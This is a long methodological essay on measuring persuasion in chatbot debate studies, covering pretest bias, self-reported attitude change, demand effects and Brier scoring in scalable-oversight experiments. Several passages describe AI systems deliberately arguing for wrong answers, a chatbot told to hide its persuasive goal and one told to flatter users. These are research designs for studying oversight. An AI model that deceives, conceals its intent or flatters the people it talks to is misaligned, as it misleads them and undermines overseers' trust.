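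None of these three studies tested a debate with a chatbot; their participants read a short text or a reworded question and could not argue back. A debate gives people more reason to stick to their first answer, because they have spent ten minutes defending it. It also gives them a stronger hint that they should reconsider. The 20 per cent reduction is the best available estimate, but the bias in a debate could well be in the opposite direction.

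### Less bias or less noise

Suppose a debate truly moves people by 0.50 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. A study that collects ratings only after the debate, with about 50 people per group, would have a standard error of 0.20. On Jordan and colleagues' overall figures, adding a first rating would shrink the measured effect to 0.40 and the standard error to about 0.10.

The biased estimate is better in most respects. An effect of 0.40 is four times its standard error, so the study would almost certainly detect it, while 0.50 is only 2.5 times its standard error. The estimate is also closer to the truth on average, as a measure of total error shows:

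typical error = √(bias² + standard error²).

This gives 0.20 without a first rating and √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14 with one.

More participants reduce the standard error but not the bias. With 200 people per group, the typical error is 0.10 without a first rating. With one, the bias is 0.10 and the standard error is 0.05, so the typical error is √(0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.11. The two designs have the same typical error at about 150 people per group. When the effect is smaller, the bias is smaller too, so a first rating remains worthwhile at larger sample sizes. Jordan and colleagues simulated studies with a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations. With about 400 participants in total, studies without a first rating detected the effect 52 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.079. Studies with a first rating detected it 89 per cent of the time, with an average error of 0.052. With about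 1,600 participants, the average errors were practically equal, at 0.040 without a first rating and 0.041 with one.

Adjusting for the first rating in a regression multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. Halving the standard error requires a correlation of about 0.87, which not every debate study will have. A correlation of 0.70 reduces it by 29 per cent. The typical error in the study with 50 people per group would then be 0.17 instead of 0.14, which is still lower than 0.20.

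Dividing the measured effect by 0.8 would correct the bias on average for short political surveys. It would turn 0.40 back into 0.50, for example. But it could easily make the estimate from one debate study worse, because the 18 comparisons ranged from a reduction of 56 per cent to an increase of 76.5 per cent, and none involved a debate.

### Asking people whether they changed their mind

A study can skip the first rating and ask people directly about any change of mind, as de Wynter and Yuan did with their debaters. People then have no earlier number to anchor on, but they have to remember what they used to think, and they are not very good at that.

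Jordan and colleagues could check this in their three information experiments, where they asked people who had answered twice whether their view had changed since earlier in the survey. The two answers differed in 30.1 per cent of about 26,300 cases. Among those whose answer had changed, only 39.1 per cent reported the change correctly. Half said their view had stayed about the same, and the remaining 10.9 per cent said it had moved in the direction opposite to the actual change. Both answers came from a single survey that took most people five to ten minutes.

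People's reports of whether their view had changed look much more accurate taken together than individually. By the paper's counts, about 28 per cent of people said their view had changed, close to the 30 per cent whose answers did. But 47 per cent of those who reported a change had given the same answer twice. Researchers who ask only afterwards could therefore get the share of people who changed their minds roughly right but misidentify who they were. That would be a serious problem if they wanted to interview the people a chatbot had persuaded.

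Some of these people may have understood themselves better than it appears from their ratings, because a rating can change when someone is only wavering and can stay the same after a small but real shift in confidence.

Memory also matters for consistency pressure, since people can't deliberately stick to an answer they have forgotten. In an experiment by Clifford and colleagues on genetically modified organisms, 40.5 per cent of people changed their answer and 58.8 per cent said that their attitude had stayed the same, but many of those who said this were mistaken. Clifford and colleagues took this as reassuring. Jordan and colleagues found that a first answer reduced the effect by 54 per cent among people who described their own change correctly and by only 2 per cent among the rest. Consistency pressure could explain this difference, but much of it could be an artefact, because more than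 four in five of the people who were correct had given the same answer twice and said so. A group made up mostly of people who didn't change their answer will show a small effect whatever their reason for not changing it. Jordan and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

A further problem with asking people directly about change is that they may report their opinion instead, which psychologists call response substitution. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) gives an example from Alabama. In 2017, a polling firm asked 575 voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Twenty-nine per cent said "more likely", but they probably meant that they supported Moore anyway.

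Ana could do the same. If the researcher asks whether the debate made her more or less favourable to GPS trackers, she might answer "more" because she favours them. The "doubled-down" option in de Wynter and Yuan's question would appeal to anyone who wanted to express a firm opinion, so the three debaters who reportedly ended more confident may have been just as confident beforehand.

Graham and Coppock tested this explanation by letting some people state their opinion before answering the question about change, which substantially reduced the exaggeration. A debate study can easily do the same by asking for the person's current position and confidence before asking about change.

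Graham and Coppock also propose replacing the question about change with two others, one asking for a person's opinion now and one asking what it would have been without the information. In 2019, they asked 4,034 Americans how strongly they supported impeaching Donald Trump, on a scale from 1 to 7, and then how they would have answered had they not known about his dealings with Ukraine. Seventy-two per cent gave the same number twice, and the average difference was 0.16 points. When Graham and Coppock compared both methods with randomised experiments, the pair of questions came closer to the true effect. A later note, *Errata*, corrects four errors in the paper but keeps its main finding, that questions about change get the direction of an effect wrong far more often than the pair does.

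After a debate, the second question might be: "Suppose you had not had this conversation. How sure would you be that yes is the right answer?" This measures what people believe the debate did to them. Graham and Coppock point out that people can be wrong about that, so the question can't replace a comparison group. A rating made before the debate is also better evidence of what someone thought then than a guess made later. Lumley (2022) makes the same point about opinion polls, where repeating a question over time detects changes much better than asking people whether they have changed. The drawback of repeating a question is that the researcher has to keep the old wording, even after thinking of a better one.

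### Testing for the effect in a debate study

A debate study can measure the effect of its own first rating by leaving it out for some participants. The Solomon four-group design, which takes its name from the psychologist Richard Solomon, does this in both the debate group and the comparison group. Suppose a chatbot always argues against a statement, and the four groups give these average agreement ratings at the end:

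| | Debate | Comparison group | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a first rating | 3.1 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| Without a first rating | 2.9 | 3.4 | −0.5 |

The last column shows that the debate lowered agreement by 0.5 points among people who rated it once and by 0.4 among people who rated it twice, so the first rating shrank the effect by 0.1 points, or a fifth. In the comparison groups, which had no debate, the first rating raised the final rating by 0.1 points. A study that omitted the first rating only in the debate group could not separate these two effects.

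This design requires many people. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the two ratings correlate at 0.70, detecting a difference of 0.1 points with 80 per cent power takes about 2,400 people in each of the four groups. Few debate studies are nearly that large. But if a first rating more than doubled the effect, as it did for the drug argument, an effect of 0.5 points would become 1.1, and about 66 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. A study of ordinary size could therefore rule out a very large bias, and researchers could combine results from several studies with the same design to look for a small one.

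A chatbot that always opposes the participant, like the one in Jiang and colleagues' study, also needs the participant's position beforehand. Researchers can remove this need by assigning the chatbot's side at random, as Salvi and colleagues did. They can also ask everyone for their position but only some people for a confidence rating. This would show whether people anchor on the number, but not whether stating a position makes them stick to it, because everyone would have stated one.

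A researcher who wants to keep the first rating for everyone can collect it several days before the debate. People are then less likely to remember their number or notice that the second question repeats the first. Whether this removes the bias is unknown, because Jordan and colleagues tested only gaps within a short survey. The longer gap also reduces precision. If it lowered the correlation between the ratings from 0.70 to 0.50, the study would need about 47 per cent more people for the same precision. Some participants won't come back, so the researcher should assign people to groups only when they return, so that dropouts between the two ratings can't make the groups different.

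### Several debates per person

Some studies save money by having each person debate more than once. A participant might argue with a chatbot about one topic and then with a person about another, while other participants do so in the opposite order. The first debate can affect the second, an effect researchers call carryover. For example, someone who has just lost to a chatbot may argue more cautiously with the next opponent.

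Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove that averaging over both debates gives the right answer if carryover is equal, on average, in the two orders. If it isn't, the estimate is off by half the difference between the two carryovers. Suppose a chatbot truly moves people 0.50 points more than a human opponent does, but people who met the chatbot first move an extra 0.20 points in their later debate with a person. If there is no carryover in the other order, the study would find a difference of 0.40.

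Researchers often test for unequal carryover and average the two debates if the test finds nothing. Liu and Zhang advise against this, because the test usually misses carryover that is large enough to matter. In one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, which used a three-point scale, a study could reliably detect a treatment effect as small as 0.20 points, but a difference in carryover only if it was at least 0.34 points. Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the difference in carryover would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Researchers can also analyse each person's first debate separately, since nothing has carried over into it.

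## Answering as the study seems to want

Ana may have lowered her rating to please the researcher. Psychologists call it a demand effect when participants change their answers because of what they think the study should show. This effect is hard to separate from the other effects of asking the same question twice.

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, came to the idea through research on hypnosis. He needed a task so pointless that people in a normal waking state would refuse it, and he couldn't find one. His team gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on each, took away their watches and promised to return eventually. People tended to keep going for hours, even when a card told them to tear up each finished sheet and start another. They explained afterwards that it must have been a test of endurance or something similar.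 These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

Orne concluded that participants want the study to succeed and want to be a "good subject", so they look for cues to its purpose and respond in a way that supports it. He called these cues demand characteristics. The before-and-after design is itself one of them. If a test comes both before and after some treatment, he wrote, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

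A debate adds a stronger cue, because the chatbot is plainly trying to change the participant's mind. De Wynter and Yuan also told their debaters beforehand that the chatbot could sound very persuasive.

### From a guess to a different answer

A demand effect occurs only if a participant guesses the study's aim, wants to help or resist, and can adjust the answer. Confidence ratings are unusually easy to adjust. A participant who wants to seem persuaded only has to pick a lower number, whereas doing well on a memory test still requires remembering the words.

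Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, describe a similar chain and point out that people can also guess wrong. Ana might think the study is about standing firm under pressure and keep her 4 to help the researcher. Other people guess right but dislike being steered, so they do the opposite.

Suppose that 80 per cent of participants guess that the study should show people giving way to the chatbot. Half of these want to help, a fifth want to resist, and everyone who acts on the guess shifts the second rating by half a point. The average demand effect is then

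0.8 × (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.12 points

towards the chatbot. I made these numbers up, but they show how a small average can hide a lot of distortion. More than half of the participants adjusted their answers, and many of the adjustments cancelled out.

People who answer in line with a study's aim may believe what they say. Corneille and Lush cite a 1966 experiment in which people had to say whether a sample of distilled water contained salt. It contained none, but in later interviews about 30 per cent of participants said they would testify at a murder trial that they had tasted salt. Likewise, a debater who expects to feel less sure may come to feel less sure. Her lower rating would then be honest even though the chatbot's arguments did little to cause it, so looking for dishonest participants wouldn't reveal the problem.

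### Why a placebo conversation doesn't remove the problem

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, point out that random assignment doesn't make demand equal in both groups, because the treatment itself can tell people what the researcher hopes to see. In a debate study, their equation becomes

measured effect = true effect + demand effect in the debate group − demand effect in the comparison group.

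A participant who argues about GPS trackers and then rates her confidence on that topic can guess which way the researchers expect her rating to move, while someone in the placebo group, who has just chatted about holidays, has no such clue. If the debate itself lowers confidence by 0.30 points and debaters take off another 0.15 to be helpful, the study will measure a fall of 0.45 compared with the placebo group.

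People in the placebo group may even realise that they are the comparison. Orne describes an experiment in which everyone spent four hours alone in a comfortable, well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. Some had signed release forms and had a red panic button, as in studies of sensory deprivation. The other ten had no button and knew that they were control subjects. Neither group experienced sensory deprivation, yet on 13 of 14 measures they differed in the direction Orne's team had predicted. The groups were small, and only six of the differences were significant even at a lenient 10 per cent level, but the overall difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

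A comparison group that reads arguments for the chatbot's side controls for this better, because its members can also guess which way the study expects their ratings to move. Jiang and colleagues' comparison group read a statement of the opposing view, so some of the demand should cancel out. Some difference may remain, since people reading a page of text get no replies and aren't pressed to respond. In Salvi and colleagues' study, everyone faced an opponent, so a general wish to look open-minded would have affected both groups.

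### Telling people the hypothesis

To test whether participants like to confirm hypotheses, researchers can tell a randomly chosen group what the hypothesis is. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 results from 52 studies that manipulated such cues. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, usually with a small correction for small samples. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a g of 0.21 is about a fifth of a point.

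The results varied widely around that average. The prediction interval, which gives a plausible range for the true effect in a new study of this kind, runs from −0.46 to 0.89. Because a cue could push answers strongly towards the hypothesis in one study and moderately away from it in another, a researcher can't correct a debate study by subtracting the average effect of 0.21.

Large online experiments have mostly found less of this effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions of the article emphasised the group's right to free speech. They gave some respondents hints about an experiment's purpose, told others the hypothesis outright, and gave different groups opposite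 expectations. On average, none of this changed the results. They also offered some respondents money to answer as the researchers expected, which occasionally made a difference, but not when they pooled all the experiments.

*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports similar results from 2,254 people on Prolific, where many debate studies also recruit. The experiments used a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group, which is the closest of the three to a debate. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed the study was about, but there was no evidence that it changed their answers. If the participants were split evenly, each experiment had about 375 people per group, enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, but it could easily have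 missed a smaller demand effect.

The strength of the cue seems to matter a lot. In seven experiments with about 19,000 people, de Quidt and colleagues told some participants that they expected people to invest, work or give more than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. The gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations over eleven tasks. When the researchers instead told participants that they would "do us a favor" by giving more (or less), the gap averaged 0.6 standard deviations. Participants evidently can adjust their answers, and many will if asked plainly.

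Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to produce false results by giving the groups in an experiment cues that pushed them in opposite directions. They tested four classic behavioural findings with students in a laboratory and participants on two online platforms. Even strong cues didn't eliminate or reverse real differences, but in the larger online samples they sometimes created false ones. This suggests that in debate studies, large effects are fairly safe, but small effects in large samples may come from such cues.

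### Do these findings apply to a debate?

Mummolo and Peterson suggest that survey experiments might resist demand effects because respondents see only one version of the material, usually within a longer questionnaire, and have no contact with a researcher who might reveal the study's aim. Most of these conditions don't hold in a before-and-after debate.

But the difficulty of guessing the hypothesis can't explain their results, since they told people what it was and the answers still didn't change. Either their respondents had little wish to help, in which case the finding should apply to debates as well, or they didn't know how, in which case it applies less well. Someone who learns that an article about free speech should make people more tolerant of a rally still has to work out what her own answer should be, but in a debate study a participant just has to move her rating towards the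 chatbot's position.

The cues also differ, since participants in these tests read only a sentence or two from the researcher, while an AI debate partner insists for ten minutes and answers every objection. Some people may concede just to be agreeable, as they might with a person, and the increase from 0.13 to 0.6 standard deviations suggests that a more insistent request could have a much larger effect.

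Repeating this kind of test in a debate study raises another problem. If nearly all participants already know that the chatbot is there to persuade them, telling them the hypothesis adds almost nothing, so their answers could stay the same even if demand effects had already distorted them badly.

I suspect demand effects in debates are usually modest too, but they could still matter because many of the effects that debate studies report are also modest. The personalised GPT-4's advantage over human debaters in Salvi and colleagues' study was about 0.3 standard deviations, not much more than the average effect in the meta-analysis.

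### When participants know that the chatbot wants to persuade them

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (July 2026), Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested what happens when people learn a chatbot's purpose before talking to it. They recruited 1,500 British adults and gave each of them one of 60 policy issues, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them before. Participants rated the policy on three questions, averaged into a score from 0 to 100, before and after exchanging two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it. Everyone read that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

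The chatbot used the same model and instructions in all three groups. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. The third saw these too, but its card added "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion" and named the position the chatbot would argue for. The card also quoted some of the chatbot's instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal.

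| What participants saw | People | Average move towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 509 | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 497 | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of people in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Disclosing the intent cut the shift roughly in half. After adjusting for first ratings, people told of the intent shifted 6.8 points less than people given only the AI label (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 issues.

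This is evidence against simple compliance. If people had changed their ratings mainly to do what was expected of them, telling them exactly what was expected should have made them change them more.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result doesn't rule out demand effects, because knowing that someone wants to persuade you can also make you resist. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite an earlier review of 12 studies in which people who were warned before a message were less persuaded by it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's intent reported arguing against it more in their heads. They also disagreed openly more often. In the chat, 15.5 per cent used phrases such as "not convinced", compared with about 7 per cent in each of the other groups. The disclosure could have made some people more compliant and a larger number more resistant. If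 it had added 2 points of compliance and 9 points of resistance, the net effect would have been a fall of 7 points, close to what the experiment found.

Participants may also have distinguished between what the chatbot wanted and what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads a prominent warning and then meets a persuasive chatbot might well conclude that the study is about whether warnings work. A good subject would then resist persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had predicted that disclosure would reduce persuasion, so demand could have contributed to their result instead of working against it. Orne suggests that people who become fully aware of what a researcher expects may also "lean over backwards to be honest" and end up biased the other way.

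Every group talked to the persuasive chatbot, so the study can't show how much of the remaining 6.3-point shift came from persuasion despite the warning, from compliance, or from answering twice.

Disclosure doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose products with the help of a chatbot. When the researchers told them that it would promote some products and labelled these as sponsored, the share who chose a promoted product fell from about 61 to 55.5 per cent, which could be due to chance. The study also checked whether people had picked products only to go along with the chatbot. If they had, they should have been quick to swap them for cash, but people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen without persuasion. A debate about GPS trackers doesn't allow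 a similar check, because participants have nothing to swap.

### Putting bounds on the demand effect

In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from the economics literature that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects. In a debate study, that might mean giving neutral instructions, assigning the chatbot's side at random, and asking about several topics when the participant debates only one. They recommend measuring how much demand effects could change the results if concerns remain.

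The 2018 paper's method is to create demand on purpose. The researcher randomly tells some people in each group to expect one result and others to expect the opposite. If these cues affect answers more than participants' own guesses about the expected result, the answer they would have given without demand lies between the answers given under the two cues.

The following table uses invented numbers for the average change in confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. The chatbot always argues against the participant's position.

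| Group | Told to expect lower confidence | Told nothing | Told to expect higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Placebo conversation | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Among people who received no cue, the treatment effect is −0.45 − (−0.05) = −0.40. The bounds come from combining opposite cues:

- largest fall: −0.55 − (+0.05) = −0.60
- smallest fall: −0.35 − (−0.15) = −0.20

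The debate therefore lowered confidence by between 0.20 and 0.60 points. Participants answering as the study seemed to want could account for up to half of the measured effect.

These bounds also have sampling error. With 150 people in each cell and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the change scores, each bound has a margin of error of about 0.20 points, so the bound closer to zero would barely be distinguishable from zero, if at all. Stronger cues would widen the bounds. If each cue moved people by 0.30 points instead of 0.10, the bounds would run from −1.00 to +0.20, and the study could no longer show whether the debate lowered confidence.

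De Quidt and colleagues applied the method to a task in which a small bonus raised people's scores by about 541 points. The bounds on this effect were 530 and 588 with mild cues, and 177 and 949 with requests for a favour. Even the wider bounds exclude zero, so demand alone can't explain why people worked harder for money.

Experimenters can give these cues without lying. In their instructions, De Quidt and colleagues wrote that they expected more (or less) from "participants who are shown these instructions". Both statements were true because the instructions included the cue.

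The method's assumptions could fail more easily in a debate than in a game or a simple task. One assumption is that the cue is stronger than people's own guess about what the researchers want, but a cue of one mild sentence may not outweigh ten minutes of argument. Another is that few people defy the cue. In a test where the same people played with and without a request for a favour, only about 3 per cent did the opposite of what the researchers asked when sharing money, and about 6 per cent when investing it. Defiance could well be more common among people who have just spent ten minutes defending an opinion.

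The method also assumes that the cue doesn't change what people would have answered anyway. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results make this doubtful for a cue given before the debate, since people who expect to be persuaded argue differently. I would put the cue after the conversation, just before the second rating, so that it can affect how people report their confidence but not how they debate.

### Asking participants what they guessed

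A simpler check is to ask people what they thought the study was about. Orne recommends starting with an open question, encouraging a guess from anyone who says "I don't know", and asking specific questions later. The interviewer should ideally not know how the person behaved in the experiment.

Participants don't always admit what they know about a study. They may think that knowing too much would spoil their data, and the researcher has little reason to press them. Orne calls this a "pact of ignorance". In *The good-subject effect* (2008), participants who had learned the hypothesis tended to confirm it, though this depended partly on how they felt about the experiment or the experimenter. According to Corneille and Lush, none of them admitted to having known the hypothesis when interviewed afterwards.

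Even honest answers about what a study was testing are hard to use. Someone who changed her mind may conclude from this that the study was about persuasion, so a link between guessing the aim and changing one's rating doesn't show which came first. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly would remove far more people from the debate group than from the comparison group, which would make the groups less alike and might leave hardly any debaters.

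Asking people who don't take part avoids some of this. The researcher describes the debate to them, shows them the questions and asks what ratings they would give before and after, then does the same with other people for the placebo conversation. If the people told about the debate predict the fall in confidence that real debaters showed, demand could explain it, but they may also just be good at predicting how an argument would affect them. If they predict no change or a rise, it is harder to believe that debaters lowered their ratings to please the researcher.

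### A follow-up in disguise

Researchers can also ask the question again in a survey that appears unrelated. Participants who don't connect the survey with the debate have no reason to give the answer they thought the debate researchers wanted.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, a discussion paper from the German research institute ZEW, tested a chatbot built to make opinions more moderate. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated how much their country should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop any support) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). They then had up to six minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. In one group, the chatbot argued for the middle option, keeping support at its current level. In the other, it discussed the topic without trying to change anyone's opinion. Everyone then described a favourite holiday, as a distraction, and answered the question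 again. The persuasive chatbot reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points relative to the comparison group.

Walter later invited the same people to a survey from a researcher account with a different name. The survey had a new layout and colours, and filler questions surrounded the one about Ukraine. Of the original participants, 70.1 per cent took part, on average 29 days after the conversation. The effect was still statistically significant.

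This is good evidence that the chatbot did more than elicit polite answers. Someone who had moved towards the middle to please the researcher would have had little reason to do so again for an apparent stranger. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the question about Ukraine was the same as before and some people may have recognised it. Others may have stuck to an answer they first gave out of politeness, though few would remember an exact number for a month.

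The comparison group makes the size of the effect harder to interpret. Walter calls that group's chatbot neutral, but it was instructed to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinion. If it hardened some opinions, part of the 20-point difference would come from that rather than from the persuasive chatbot. The disguise doesn't rule this out, because hardened opinions could also last a month.

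A disguised follow-up is less informative when the effect has disappeared. The debaters may have been answering politely in the original study, or they may have been persuaded and then forgotten the arguments. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by sending a disguised survey to a random half of the participants and, on the same day, an open follow-up from the original study to the other half. Forgetting should reduce the effect equally in both halves, so a larger effect in the open survey would suggest that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

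## When the question has a correct answer

Nobody can check whether Ana was right to become less sure about GPS trackers. If the question had a correct answer, a researcher could compare both of her ratings with it. A second kind of debate study uses questions like that. The participant acts as a judge instead of arguing. They watch AI systems argue, or get advice from a single one, and decide which answer is right.

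These studies belong to research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems with more knowledge than their supervisors. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only one AI adviser. In many studies, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

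It also helps with demand effects if the researcher knows the correct answer. A judge who wants to please the researcher can report feeling surer, but she can't deliberately move towards the correct answer without knowing what it is. If she has only one adviser, she can still try to please the researcher by agreeing with the adviser.

### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are correct. When a well-calibrated person is 80 per cent sure, about 80 per cent of those answers turn out to be right. A common way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score:

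Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the person's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and researchers average them over many answers.

Suppose a judge keeps the same answer throughout a debate, but her stated probability that it is right rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Her answer is | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
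| wrong | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |

Her change score is the same in both rows. But the extra confidence worsens her score by 0.45 if she is wrong and improves it by only 0.15 if she is right, so it improves her average score only if such answers are right more than 75 per cent of the time. A judge who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

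The Brier score also depends on how much people know. Suppose two groups are each right 70 per cent of the time. In one, everybody says 70 per cent on every question, which gives an average score of 0.21. In the other, people say 90 per cent on half of the questions and 50 per cent on the rest, and are right at those rates, which gives an average of 0.17. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better (lower) score because its members can tell which of their answers are more likely to be right.

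### Why "I have some idea" has no score

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people "How confident are you that you now know the correct answer?" and offered five buttons. The first was labelled "I'm just guessing", the third "I have some idea" and the fifth "I'm certain". The second and fourth had no label.

To calculate a Brier score from these buttons, a researcher has to decide what probability each one stands for, and that choice can reverse the result. Suppose a group moves from "I have some idea" to "I'm certain", and 80 per cent of its answers are right both times. If the buttons are spaced evenly from 0.5 to 1, these two stand for 0.75 and 1, and the average score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20. If they stand for 0.6 and 0.9, it improves from 0.20 to 0.17.

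Without any conversion, a researcher can check whether people who choose higher buttons are right more often. In the first of Recchia and colleagues' two studies, before getting any help, participants correctly answered 55 per cent of all the questions and 60 per cent of those they rated above "just guessing". The buttons therefore carried a little information about accuracy.

In the paper's step-by-step description, participants use only the buttons before talking to the AI, then give a probability and choose a button afterwards. According to the main text, they also gave a probability beforehand, which is probably correct because the analysis compares probabilities from both times. A study that collected probabilities only afterwards could check whether they were well calibrated, but not whether they had improved, because an earlier answer such as "I have some idea" can't be compared numerically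 with 80 per cent.

### Two debaters or one adviser

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have firm views. They surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and selected 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

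The judges assessed claims such as "Stealth transmissions play only a minor role in COVID-19's spread". They answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Then they either followed three rounds of debate between two copies of GPT-4o or spent three rounds with one copy that argued for a randomly chosen answer. In both formats they could ask questions, but they couldn't look at the sources. Finally, they gave their answer and confidence again. Each format produced 448 sessions.

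| | Right before | Right after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.272 | 0.231 |
| One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Before any help, the judges scored slightly worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent every time. Debate brought their score just below that baseline, and the single adviser took it well above.

Part of the improvement after debate reflects better answers rather than better calibration. If every judge had stated the group's success rate each time, the score would have fallen from 0.233 to 0.210 as accuracy rose, a little over half of the actual fall. Even after the debate, the judges' individual ratings did worse than a constant rating of 70 per cent would have. With the single adviser, accuracy hardly changed, so almost all of the deterioration came from confidence that matched the truth less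 well.

Rahman and colleagues also measured how far confidence shifted towards the truth. They weighted confidence by correctness, which seems to mean using the signed score, positive for the right answer and negative for the wrong one. After debate, this measure rose by 14.6 points among sceptics and 15.3 among mainstream judges. After consultancy, it rose by 6.9 points among sceptics, which could be due to chance, and fell by 12.6 among mainstream judges.

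Like any signed score, this one mostly reflects people who switch answers. If confidence averages 70, a switch from the wrong answer to the right one adds 140 points. The share of mainstream judges with the right answer rose by 6.9 percentage points after debate, which would account for nearly 10 of the 15.3 points. The measure therefore adds less to the accuracy figures than it seems to.

The changes in confidence among people who didn't switch are more informative. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after still became more confident after a debate, but by 9.9 points, compared with 20.0 points with a single adviser.

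Even with one adviser, judges were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was right. When the adviser correctly opposed a wrong answer, 75 per cent of judges ended up right, while 51 per cent gave up a right answer when the adviser wrongly opposed it. Accuracy still fell slightly in these sessions because more judges had started out right than wrong.

Rahman and colleagues did not randomly assign judges to the two formats, which weakens the comparison. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Starting accuracy was similar in the two formats, but careful people may learn more from whatever they hear, and the judges in the debates had already had practice. These differences could explain some of debate's ten-point advantage.

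### Accuracy by starting confidence

Rahman and colleagues also split the sessions by how confident the judge was at the start.

| Starting confidence | Right after debate | Right after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 76.7% | 56.4% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 66.7% | 56.3% |
| Strong (70–100) | 70.7% | 63.4% |

Debate did better at every level of initial confidence. The gap was largest among judges who started with low confidence, but the percentages for that group could have come from as few as 30 debate sessions, so the 76.7 per cent figure is probably imprecise.

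The low group also shows a problem with the scale. On a true-or-false question, someone who gives their own answer a 30 per cent chance of being right should have chosen the other answer. The paper's figures imply that judges in this group were initially right about 57 per cent of the time in the debate sessions and 49 per cent in the others, roughly what guessing would produce, so they evidently used low numbers to mean "I don't know" rather than "I am probably wrong".

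A Brier score penalises guessers who write a low number instead of 50. A guesser who writes 10 and is right half the time averages 0.41, while one who writes 50 averages 0.25. If a debate prompted the first guesser to write 50 next time, her score would improve even if she had learned nothing. This probably had little effect on the overall result if so few sessions started that low, but it could matter a lot in a study where most people are guessing.

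A slider that divides 100 per cent between the two answers avoids the problem, because 50–50 is the obvious way to express ignorance. Recchia and colleagues used one in their second study. In their first study, participants practised stating probabilities with a bag containing eight balls marked A and two marked B.

### An adviser that is usually right

An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is unlike most chatbots people consult. Recchia and colleagues used an adviser that was right on exactly three-quarters of the questions, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

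In the first study, 192 people on Prolific each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. A random half first read the model's arguments for both options.

Chatting helped, but participants ended up right only 71 per cent of the time, against the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the model's original answers. They did show some judgement, because a typical participant multiplied the odds they gave to the model's original answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

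Reading both arguments made no clear difference to overall accuracy. It made people less inclined to adopt the model's answer, and in an exploratory analysis they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Yet their final Brier score was worse, at 0.376 against 0.329 for people who hadn't read the arguments. Recchia and colleagues explain that those who hadn't read them deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. That trust improved their score, but would have made it much worse if the model had been wrong half the time. A good Brier score can therefore result from a reliable source as well as from good judgement.

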